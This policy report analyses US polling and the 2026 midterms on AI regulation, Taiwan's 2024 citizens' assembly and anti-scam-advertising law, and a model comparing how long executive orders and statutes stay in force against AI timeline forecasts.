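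Buchanan gave his figure at a *Newsweek* webinar on 10 November. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports it without the question's wording or the sample size, but "bottom option" suggests that people picked from a list. Other polls that asked for a single issue got similar results. Cato Institute (2026) cites an October survey by *The New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1 per cent chose AI and data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll that put AI data centres at 3 per cent. The polling firm TrueDot, which OpenAI paid to survey 1,952 registered voters, also got 3 per cent.

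| What the pollster asked | Poll | Share naming AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| How big a factor was this issue in your vote? | Voter Poll, November | 56 per cent "crucial" or "major" |
| How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? | TrueDot, half the sample | 57 per cent "a lot" or "some" |
| Did those positions influence your vote at all? If yes, how much? | TrueDot, the other half | 33 per cent said they had an influence |
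| Which issue is most important in your vote? | TrueDot, whole sample | 3 per cent |
| Which issue is most important for the country? | NBC News, October | 3 per cent |
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal, after the election | 1 per cent |

Voters who rate issues one at a time can call all of them important. In the exit poll, 90 per cent rated government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 per cent the cost of living, 74 per cent the war in Iran and 73 per cent immigration enforcement. AI came last of the five, at 56 per cent. On average, voters rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major. When voters may pick only one issue, someone who cares a great deal about AI but slightly more about grocery prices is not counted under AI.

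TrueDot's experiment also shows that a question's wording can inflate an issue's apparent influence. The firm split its sample at random, so the two halves should have held similar opinions. Asking one half first whether data centres had mattered at all cut the share who reported an influence by 24 points, far more than chance would produce in samples of that size. Asking directly how much something mattered assumes that it did, and many people politely go along. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but random assignment makes the gap between the halves hard to dismiss.

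The categories also overlap. Voters' main complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity bills, as Reason points out, so someone angry about a data centre may pick "cost of living" from a list. The 1 per cent therefore understates how many people had AI in mind. The 56 per cent overstates how many let it decide their vote, and neither figure measures how many would have voted differently if no candidate had mentioned AI.

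### Polls on rules and pauses

Polls about what the government should do with AI find much larger majorities. In a 2025 poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition with China, Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, sponsored a poll on superhuman AI. The Pew Research Center, which takes no position on AI policy, asked people which mistake worried them more.

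| Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, for the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80 per cent for rules, 9 per cent for speed |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64 per cent said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5 per cent wanted fast, unregulated development |
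| Pew Research Center, published April 2025 | 5,410 adults, August 2024 | Whether the government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 58 per cent feared not far enough, 21 per cent too far |

In Gallup's poll, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans chose rules. Support on that scale is rare in American politics. Cygnal's post-election poll found that AI drove 1 per cent of votes, but Buchanan said that respondents, when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

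Question wording also affects support for pausing AI research. In April 2023 the pollster YouGov found that between 58 and 61 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some AI research, depending on how it described the proposal. The research group Rethink Priorities used a more neutral description and found that supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one, with 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. These were separate surveys rather than an experiment, so wording may not explain all of the difference between them.

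### What a vote can reveal

Even a voter with firm views on AI can vote only for a candidate, who also has positions on other issues. Suppose five voters care equally about the economy, immigration and AI. Three of them each agree with the Democrat on a different pair of issues and with the Republican on the remaining one, so they vote for the Democrat. The other two agree with the Republican on all three issues. The Democrat wins by three votes to two, although on each issue three of the five voters prefer the Republican's position.

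The political scientist Robert Dahl attacked such claims in *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990). Presidents since Andrew Jackson had said that the people chose their policies by electing them, and Dahl answered that an election result alone cannot show why people voted as they did. Ronald Reagan's supporters claimed a mandate in 1980 after he won just under 51 per cent of the popular vote. Dahl denied that a president has any special right to say what an election meant, and a new majority in Congress has no more right to do so. If winning were enough to create a mandate, Trump would also have had one to revoke Biden's AI order, because Republicans had promised to do so in their 2024 platform.

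Surveys can ask about each issue separately, but Philip Converse doubted in 1964 that many people have opinions on each one. He studied the same Americans' answers to interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews almost at random. John Zaller's less bleak explanation, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), was that most people have several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer with whichever comes to mind first. TrueDot's result fits this theory well, because adding one question changed what people reported about their own votes.

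Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels go further in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), arguing that most people vote according to party and social identity, while others punish whoever is in office for recent hardship, including hardship no government caused. Their best-known example is a fall in Woodrow Wilson's vote in New Jersey beach towns after shark attacks in 1916. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later re-examined the evidence and found little sign that shark attacks affect elections.

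The broader argument, which does not depend on the shark example, describes 2026 reasonably well. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump and says economic frustration hurt his party. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the winning coalition as united against Trump but split over the issues that matter most.

### Why large majorities should still count

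Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended public opinion in *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had repeated over five decades and found that the overall results of most had not changed significantly. Individuals may answer carelessly, but their errors partly cancel out in a large sample. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues argued in 2008 that much of the instability Converse found comes from relying on single survey questions. When they averaged a person's answers to several questions on the same subject, opinions looked far steadier.

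Gallup's result deserves to be taken seriously because random answers would have split close to evenly between rules and speed, and Republicans would not have agreed with Democrats by accident. Voters can set a direction and leave the details to legislators. Few citizens have read a tax bill, but Congress is still expected to consider what they want from the tax system.

The 80 per cent majority in Gallup's poll suggests there is little public support for removing AI safety rules, or for blocking states from making them without a federal replacement. But legislators cannot cite it as support for Lieu's shutdown bill, the FRONTIER Act or stricter liability, because respondents did not say which of these they preferred.

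### Five tests for an AI mandate

A poll majority comes closer to a mandate when people care about the issue, hold their view steadily, know the policy's downsides and agree on a particular measure. They must also have had a choice between candidates who differed on it. Opinion on AI meets the steadiness condition better than it meets the others.

Gallup respondents ranked AI and data centres tenth of eleven issues in importance, or salience, ahead of only climate change, according to the Cato Institute. Officials risk few votes by ignoring a preference that voters hold sincerely but don't consider urgent, as Trump found when he declined to enforce the TikTok law. The issue was probably gaining importance, though. A Reason article notes that only 3 per cent called data centres a top issue, but that nobody would have in 2024.

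General unease about AI looks stable since 2023. The share of Americans telling Pew they were more concerned than excited about its growing use rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023 and was still 50 per cent in 2025. Opposition to data centres is much newer. Emerson College found it growing in July 2026, and Reason calls the change in opinion rapid. Zaller found that the public tends to divide along party lines once party leaders do, which is a reason for caution about both trends. In 2026 Trump was almost alone in speaking up for data centres. If most Republican leaders joined him, Republican voters might follow.

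Few pollsters have tested whether people would accept the drawbacks of AI rules. Gallup did mention slower development, but that drawback is abstract to someone who does not build AI. Gallup did not ask whether people would give up a product they use every day, as Fable 5's customers had to, or accept that a Chinese company might take the lead.

Such details can change opinion substantially, as polling on health policy shows. In January 2019 the research group KFF found 56 per cent of Americans in favour of a single national health plan. Support fell to 37 per cent when interviewers said most people would pay more tax, and to 26 per cent when they said some patients would wait longer for treatment. It rose to 71 per cent when they said the plan would guarantee health insurance as a right. KFF gave only one side's argument at a time, so none of these figures is the public's true opinion. A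 citizens' assembly can come closer to that opinion because it lets people study the costs before they answer.

Agreement also weakens as proposals become more specific. The 64 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's poll combines people who would allow superhuman AI once developers had proved it safe with people who would never allow it. Both groups could vote for a halt today, but they would disagree about when to lift it. Gallup found that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. That is closer to an actual policy, but it doesn't specify who would choose the experts or whether a failed test would stop a release.

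Some voters had a real choice about data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals and beat Governor Greg Abbott. But Abbott had grown more sceptical of data centres before the election, as had Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who won. When both candidates move toward the voters' position, the public may get the policy it wants, but the result no longer shows how strongly voters felt about it.

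It is also unclear how much the issue helped Democrats. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) draws on an August survey of 1,000 adults. Opponents of local data centres favoured the Democratic House candidate by 48 per cent to 25, and some link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who already planned to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's complaint. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, but that comparison is also misleading if they chose the theme mainly in difficult districts.

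### Public First and Leading the Future

Candidates seldom debated how to control AI models, but two rival funding networks tried to influence who would write the rules. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stricter regulation. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

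NDTV Profit (2026) puts the totals at more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won (59 per cent). Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48 (85 per cent), with two races still uncalled. The difference is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because Leading the Future funded many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on the subject.

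Most of the Republicans whom either AI super PAC network backed in the tightest races lost, according to a *Fortune* tally cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But Republicans also lost in many places where nobody had spent AI money, so the nickname may have made little difference.

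The most expensive election fight over AI gave voters almost no choice on AI policy. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. A voter who wanted strict rules could have picked either man, and Leading the Future's spending did not elect an opponent of regulation.

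Two candidates who had worked on state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of the Colorado act that his state later replaced. Few other members have experience writing AI laws. But some of the winners that Leading the Future supported may disappoint its donors. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, whom it supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state regulation.

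### Forty-one local votes

Some Americans voted directly on data centres. Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, counted 41 local contests, and opponents of development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. Lundry counts 47 measures in ten states, of which the restrictive side won 46. The totals differ because the trackers do not all count the same measures, but they agree that developers won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

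Across Lundry's 47 measures, the restrictive side won 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 per cent voted to overturn four rezonings, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Opposition crossed party lines. Trish (2026) notes in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* that heavily Republican Edgewater, Florida, and heavily Democratic Alhambra, California, both voted for bans.

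These votes are better evidence than a poll because most had consequences. A town that refuses a data centre gives up the tax revenue, and voters knew this, since earlier CBS polling found that more people thought data centres good for local revenue than bad. However, ten of Lundry's 47 measures were advisory, recording voters' opinions without changing the law. These produced the largest majorities, averaging 81 per cent for the restrictive side, compared with 71 per cent for bans on facilities above a certain size.

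The five measures that set general procedures without mentioning data centres averaged only 51 per cent support. One of them, in Harwood, would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. About three-quarters of 430 voters rejected it. Local leaders had argued that restrictions would cost the town revenue, and a data centre was already under construction. The low average should worry supporters of AI legislation, because audits and incident reports are also procedures. But five measures is a very small sample, and naming AI companies on the ballot might have drawn more support.

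Large local majorities against data centres do not establish that there is a national one. The measures appeared in towns where people already had a dispute or had gathered signatures, so the towns were not a random sample. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly, 40 per cent to 40, on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent in their own town. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the local results in calling for a national ban, but many people who reject a data centre nearby would apparently accept one elsewhere. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, warned against reading the votes as a national mandate because some regions want the investment.

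The 41 contests decided how particular communities use their land. Nobody voted on whether a company must test a model before release, report an escaped agent or obey a shutdown order. Even people who oppose data centres mostly do so for other reasons. When the researchers in The Conversation asked people for their reasons in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment and 13 per cent a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Blocking enough data centres could slow the training of new models, but developers can also build elsewhere. Google, for example, announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

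### How Congress reacts to a perceived mandate

Members of Congress may act on a mandate whether or not voters meant to give one. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson identified three elections after which people in Washington widely agreed that voters had sent a message: Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964, Reagan's victory in 1980 and the Republican takeover of Congress in 1994. After each, some members shifted their usual voting toward the supposed message because they feared losing their seats if they had misjudged the public. The change wore off as they recovered their confidence, but by then Congress had passed major laws.

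The 1994 election is the closest parallel, since it was also a midterm in which the president's party lost both chambers. Republicans claimed a mandate for their Contract with America, a list of promised bills, though polls showed that most voters had never heard of it. The House still passed many of the bills within a hundred days, but the Senate and President Bill Clinton stopped several.

Something similar may have started in November 2026. The 56 per cent figure was in the news by the day after the election, before Buchanan presented his 1 per cent, and Lau and colleagues cite it for their mandate. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members would now fear opposing voters on AI more than they feared the industry's money.

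A perceived mandate would help most in the first months of 2027, while members are still unsure what the voters meant. A bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out, and Trump's signature. Support gained this quickly may also not last. A member who supports a shutdown law because of the exit poll may abandon it when a company withdraws a popular product and constituents complain. Sponsors could gauge that risk beforehand by polling voters on the actual bill, stating its likely drawbacks and giving half the sample the opponents' case first.

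## Taiwan's 2024 online citizens' assembly on AI-generated fraud

American polls found large majorities for AI rules but seldom told people about the rules' drawbacks. A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, time to study an issue before they advise on it. Many assemblies take months, but Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held one on AI in a single afternoon, on 23 March 2024. The legislature passed an anti-fraud law that covers deepfake advertisements 111 days later. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, presents the assembly as a response to scam advertising. If the assembly shaped the law, a government can get useful advice from the public in weeks.

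### From text message to statute

Criminals were using the names and faces of famous people, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to advertise fake investments on social media. Tang says Taiwan could not censor such material from the top down, so the ministry asked the public what to do.

The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected mobile numbers. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) records 1,760 valid responses and 447 attendees. The organisers, from a Taiwanese university and Stanford, balanced the public sample by age, gender and region, and recruited people who work in digital industries.

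According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, seven experts advised on a handbook that gave arguments for and against each proposal. On the day, participants watched two short videos and then met online in 44 groups of about ten. Software timed the speakers, managed the queue and prompted quiet members to talk. The groups chose questions for a panel of eight experts.

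| Date | Stage | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2024 | Experts advise on the briefing material | – |
| 23 March | 447 people deliberate online | 46 |
| 17 April | The ministry meets Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | 25 |
| 9 May | The cabinet approves the anti-fraud bill | 22 |
| 12 July | The legislature passes it | 64 |
| 1 January 2025 | Platforms must verify advertisers and disclose who they are | 173 |

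The longest wait came after the vote, while the ministry decided which platforms the law covered and wrote detailed rules.

According to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, platforms must now verify the identity of whoever places or pays for an advertisement and ensure that any AI-generated likeness of a person is labeled. They must remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of an official notice. A platform that fails to act can be liable, together with the advertiser, for victims' losses. In serious cases, the government can slow or block access to the platform.

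### What discussion changed

The assembly used deliberative polling, a method developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers survey a random sample, give participants balanced information and time to talk, and then ask the same questions again. Random sampling, which good ordinary polls also use, keeps activists and companies from dominating the group. A deliberative poll adds a briefing and discussion, so participants hear the objections to a proposal before they answer again, and researchers can see how much of its support remains.

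In Taiwan, 436 people completed both surveys. They rated most statements from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as agreement. The table gives the percentage who agreed.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1 | 55.6 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that breach information standards until someone reviews and corrects them | 90.4 | 83.5 |
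| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9 | 85.5 |
| AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67.2 | 76.5 |
| AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16.1 | 34.9 |

The first row is the best argument for the method. An ordinary poll would have shown overwhelming support for disclosing algorithms, but that support fell by about a third in an afternoon, while support for fines hardly changed. A minister choosing between the two policies could not have learned this from the first survey. Participants also came to see more good and more harm in AI, roughly as one would hope of people who had just heard both sides.

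The published accounts mention no comparison group that answered twice without deliberating, so some of the change could come from repeating the survey. Discussion also did not force people to choose between holding platforms or the government primarily responsible for information integrity. Afterwards, 85 per cent agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86 per cent agreed that the government should, so at least 71 per cent agreed with both.

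The sample was also less representative than its organisers say. Tang calls the participants statistically the same as the wider population, and elsewhere says they mirrored it in education and occupation. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, 88 per cent of participants had at least a college education and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work. Fewer than one in a hundred of the text messages produced a valid response, and people who volunteer to spend a Saturday discussing AI online are likely to be unusual. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and region, which does little to correct for education.

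### How much the assembly shaped the law

The law's main provisions originated before the assembly. In October 2023, the Taipei Times (2023) reported that platforms had to remove fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 for each violation.

Advertiser verification also predated the assembly. A Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes a 2023 Taiwanese law that made platforms verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it. In 2024, regulators were still dissatisfied with how the company had dealt with the problem and demanded that it verify every advertiser. On this account, officials' frustration with Meta led to the broader rule.

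The organisers' records support this. The assembly's subject was "information integrity", a broad term that includes misinformation and forged media. None of the survey results the Ministry of Digital Affairs published concerns verifying advertisers or making platforms compensate victims. The closest recorded idea is giving each user an anonymous digital identity, which participants leaned towards. At the April meeting, the ministry and the companies discussed how to detect and label AI-generated content and whether the companies would submit their language models for testing. The ministry claims only that the public's views align with the bill.

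Tang has credited participants with proposing both verification and liability. They may have done so, since a questionnaire written in advance would not show what people suggested in their groups. The ministry's summary records that participants asked how Taiwan could enforce fines against foreign companies, and whether the fines might be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules. The final law addresses both problems. But the cabinet approved the bill only 47 days after the assembly, and Euroview's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024) shows that the bill already required platforms to verify and disclose advertisers' identities. Officials are very unlikely to have drafted it from scratch in that time.

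The assembly's influence is most plausible on deepfakes. About 90 per cent of participants wanted labels on AI-generated material, and the law requires them in advertisements that show a person's likeness. But the law would probably have passed in much the same form without the assembly. Taiwan's experience is therefore good evidence that a government can consult the public without delaying a bill, but weak evidence that the public can help write one in a few weeks.

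### Scam advertisements since the law

Removing advertisements after a complaint had not been enough. According to the National Police Agency (2024), police asked platforms to take down more than 130,000 investment scams in the year to June 2024, but similar ones kept appearing.

The digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut the rate of investment scam advertisements by 96 per cent and of impersonations by 94 per cent. Meta's internal tests found a much smaller effect, an immediate fall of up to 29 per cent in scam advertisements in places that required verification. Both estimates may be right, because Meta measured the effect of verification, whereas the ministry described a year in which it also scanned advertisements with its own AI system and opened a complaints portal. Both had an interest in the result, though Meta's staff were not writing for the public. No independent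 evaluation has separated the law's effect from that of the other measures.

Some of the fraud also moved abroad. According to Meta's documents, when the company blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often to users in other countries. Taiwan's consumers gained, but the worldwide benefit was smaller than the Taiwanese figures suggest.

The threat of large fines seems to have changed Meta's behaviour. Its staff calculated that penalties for ignoring the rules would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline. Actual fines have been modest. The ministry fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025, including NT$15 million for 23 cases of incomplete disclosure, according to TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency*.

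More recent figures are hard to interpret. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024. A rise in removals can mean better detection or more scams. Later that month opposition lawmakers complained that fraud had cost people NT$164.3 billion in two years and that about 90% of scam advertisements came from Meta's platforms, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. The total does not separate losses caused by advertising from other fraud losses, so it cannot show that the law failed.

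Few AI measures have had such an easy start. The government already wanted to act before it consulted anyone. It needed no secret evidence to make its case, since most Taiwanese knew what a scam advertisement was and anyone could look at one on a phone. According to news carried by the National Immigration Agency, ruling and opposition lawmakers joined forces at the committee stage to toughen the penalties, which suggests that the law will last.

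### A standing assembly for an AI emergency

A government could save time by recruiting an assembly before it needs one. Members would already know the basics of AI and how to use the software, so experts would only have to prepare a briefing on the particular danger. Going by Taiwan's timetable, the assembly might then report in two or three weeks. That would be soon enough to advise legislators on whether to renew a sixty-day halt to training, though too late to have advised Lutnick on the evening he acted against Fable 5.

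The assembly would have to address questions that two hundred people chosen by lot can answer, such as how much disruption they would accept to avoid a given risk and how sure officials should be before taking a popular product away. They cannot work out whether a jailbreak gives attackers a new ability. The assembly could consider some of the questions suited to it in ordinary times, so that officials had its answers before a crisis.

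Whoever sets the agenda would have a lot of influence. Taiwan's organisers chose four topics, and three of them asked *how* large platforms should use AI to protect information. Participants had less opportunity to consider whether platforms should use AI for this at all. A president could similarly ask an assembly how long a halt should last without asking whether there should be one.

Belgium's German-speaking community has a partial solution. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has picked the topics for separate citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament must respond to their recommendations. The assemblies usually deliberate over several weekends, so the model would need a faster procedure for emergencies. In November 2024, vTaiwan, a volunteer group that organises online policy discussions, let its members vote on the topic of a meeting, and they chose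 to discuss whether the central government should make such deliberation a permanent institution. But volunteers who vote on an agenda tend to care about the subject already, so an organised group would find it harder to capture a council chosen by lot.

In an emergency, the legislature could let the council write the main question and give the opposition the right to add another. The briefing would be harder to arrange. Taiwan's experts could draw on public knowledge about deepfakes, but in the first days of an AI crisis, most of the people who understand what happened may work for the company involved. The company, the government and independent critics would each need to contribute to the briefing, and members would have to hear which facts were still in dispute. Members would need security clearance to see classified evidence, and requiring it would soon make them a less ordinary group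 of citizens.

### Can a sample consent for everyone?

Tang compares assembly members to jurors and calls the arrangement a "lottocracy". The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such a group power over everyone else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that deliberation changes participants' views, so their conclusions may no longer match what the public thinks. Other citizens would then have to follow conclusions they do not share, reached by people they did not choose and cannot remove, which she calls blind deference.

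The fall in Taiwanese participants' support for disclosing algorithms illustrates her point. If the first survey was close to public opinion, a government that dropped the policy because of the second would be asking most citizens to defer to the revised judgment of a few hundred strangers. Participants' trust in the ministry that commissioned the event also rose by about nine points, but people who did not take part had no such experience.

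Sharing a voter's age, region and gender also does not give a participant that voter's permission, and the two may disagree about AI. Jurors decide particular cases under laws that elected legislators wrote, so their authority does not come from resembling the population.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defends assemblies chosen by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020), replies that elections are not the only democratic way to pick representatives. A lottery gives every citizen an equal chance to serve, whereas elections favour people with money, connections or a talent for campaigning. This is a strong reply to the view that only politicians can represent the public, but it does not fully answer Lafont, because voters can at least remove a legislator who gets something badly wrong.

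Irish voters make the final decision on constitutional changes that the country's citizens' assemblies recommend. In 2018 they voted by 66 per cent to 34 to lift the constitutional ban on abortion, as an assembly had advised. But on 8 March 2024, about two weeks before Taiwan's event, they rejected an amendment on family by 68 per cent and one on care by 74 per cent. Both were based on another assembly's recommendations, though the government had changed some of the wording.

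An AI emergency would leave no time for a referendum, but a standing assembly could still publish its advice and reasons before legislators voted on whether to extend an emergency order. Legislators who ignored the advice would have to explain why, and voters could hold them responsible whether they followed it or not. Taiwan's anti-fraud law likewise got its authority from an elected legislature that was free to reject it.

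## Acting now or waiting: a worked calculation

A standing citizens' assembly might advise legislators within three weeks, while an ordinary statute takes years. How much this difference matters depends on when powerful AI arrives, meaning AI that can do most skilled intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as humans. A statute will probably come too late if powerful AI arrives next year, but if it arrives in twenty years, a later president will probably have revoked today's executive order long before then. Forecasters disagree about the date, but an official can still work out what each forecast implies.

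### Forecasts from next year to mid-century

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published one of the shortest detailed AI timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to powerful AI as defined here, will arrive before 2028.

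The slow end comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does.

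| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What arrives | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65 per cent chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None stated |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target the company set itself |
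| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | July 2026 | A "general AI system" that, among other tests, can assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2047 | If it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 | If it happens before 2100 |

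Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The experts' median date assumes that AGI comes this century, which matters when comparing the dates. Including the 20 per cent chance that it does not moves their median to about 2057, by rough interpolation.

### Why the dates differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi lists half a dozen milestones that people call "timelines", from the first system with a given ability to the moment when humans can no longer change the outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Forecasters also make different assumptions about politics. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if companies go as fast as technically feasible, whereas the institute's panel had to allow for governments slowing them down.

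The AI Futures forecasters brought their dates forward largely because of a November report by METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. But *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

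Sceptics also have data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI. He finds that the systems reliably complete much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that this gap widened between June and October. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not published comparable figures, so he and METR were partly describing different companies.

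Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In the institute's own survey, the panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80 per cent reliability. A model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. However, a forecaster who is right about benchmarks may still be wrong about how soon AI will replace lawyers.

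The fast forecasts are also unstable. Before he read METR's report, Eli Lifland, the November update's lead author, had expected the superhuman researcher in about 2030. In August his group had been encouraged that three methods of predicting fully automated coding gave similar dates. One member of the AI Futures Project attributed much of an earlier disagreement with a colleague to "vibes". Experts elsewhere are just as unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about as much of the variation in forecasts as disagreement between experts did.

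### The chance that a measure is in force

An official choosing between an order and a statute can compare them by the chance that each will be in force when powerful AI arrives. If arrival and repeal each have a constant yearly rate, that chance is

**q × L × exp(−L × t) / (L + r)**

The inputs below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Order | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the government adopts the measure at all | 1 | 0.5 |
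| t | Years until it takes effect | 0.1 | 2 |
| r | Yearly rate of repeal once it is in force | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| L | Yearly rate at which powerful AI arrives, if it has not arrived already | 0.69 divided by the median wait in years | The same |

The calculation multiplies three probabilities. The first, exp(−L × t), is the chance that powerful AI does not arrive before the measure takes effect. The second, L / (L + r), is the chance that AI then arrives before the measure is repealed, which is one half if L and r are equal. The third, q, is the chance that the measure passes.

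If the median wait is two years, L is about 0.35. The order has a 97 per cent chance of taking effect in time and then about a 50 per cent chance of surviving until AI arrives, which gives 48 per cent. The statute has a 50 per cent chance of being in time and an 87 per cent chance of surviving, but only a 50 per cent chance of passing, which gives 22 per cent.

The next table repeats this calculation for other waiting periods. Its last column adds a temporary order that expires after two years, when the statute is due.

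| Median wait | Order | Statute | Temporary order, then statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62% | 12% | 65% |
| 2 years | 48% | 22% | 57% |
| 5 years | 28% | 28% | 45% |
| 20 years | 9% | 19% | 24% |

One year from December 2026 is close to the AI Futures forecast, five years is a little earlier than Metaculus's date, and twenty years is close to the superforecasters' date. The order and the statute tie at about five years.

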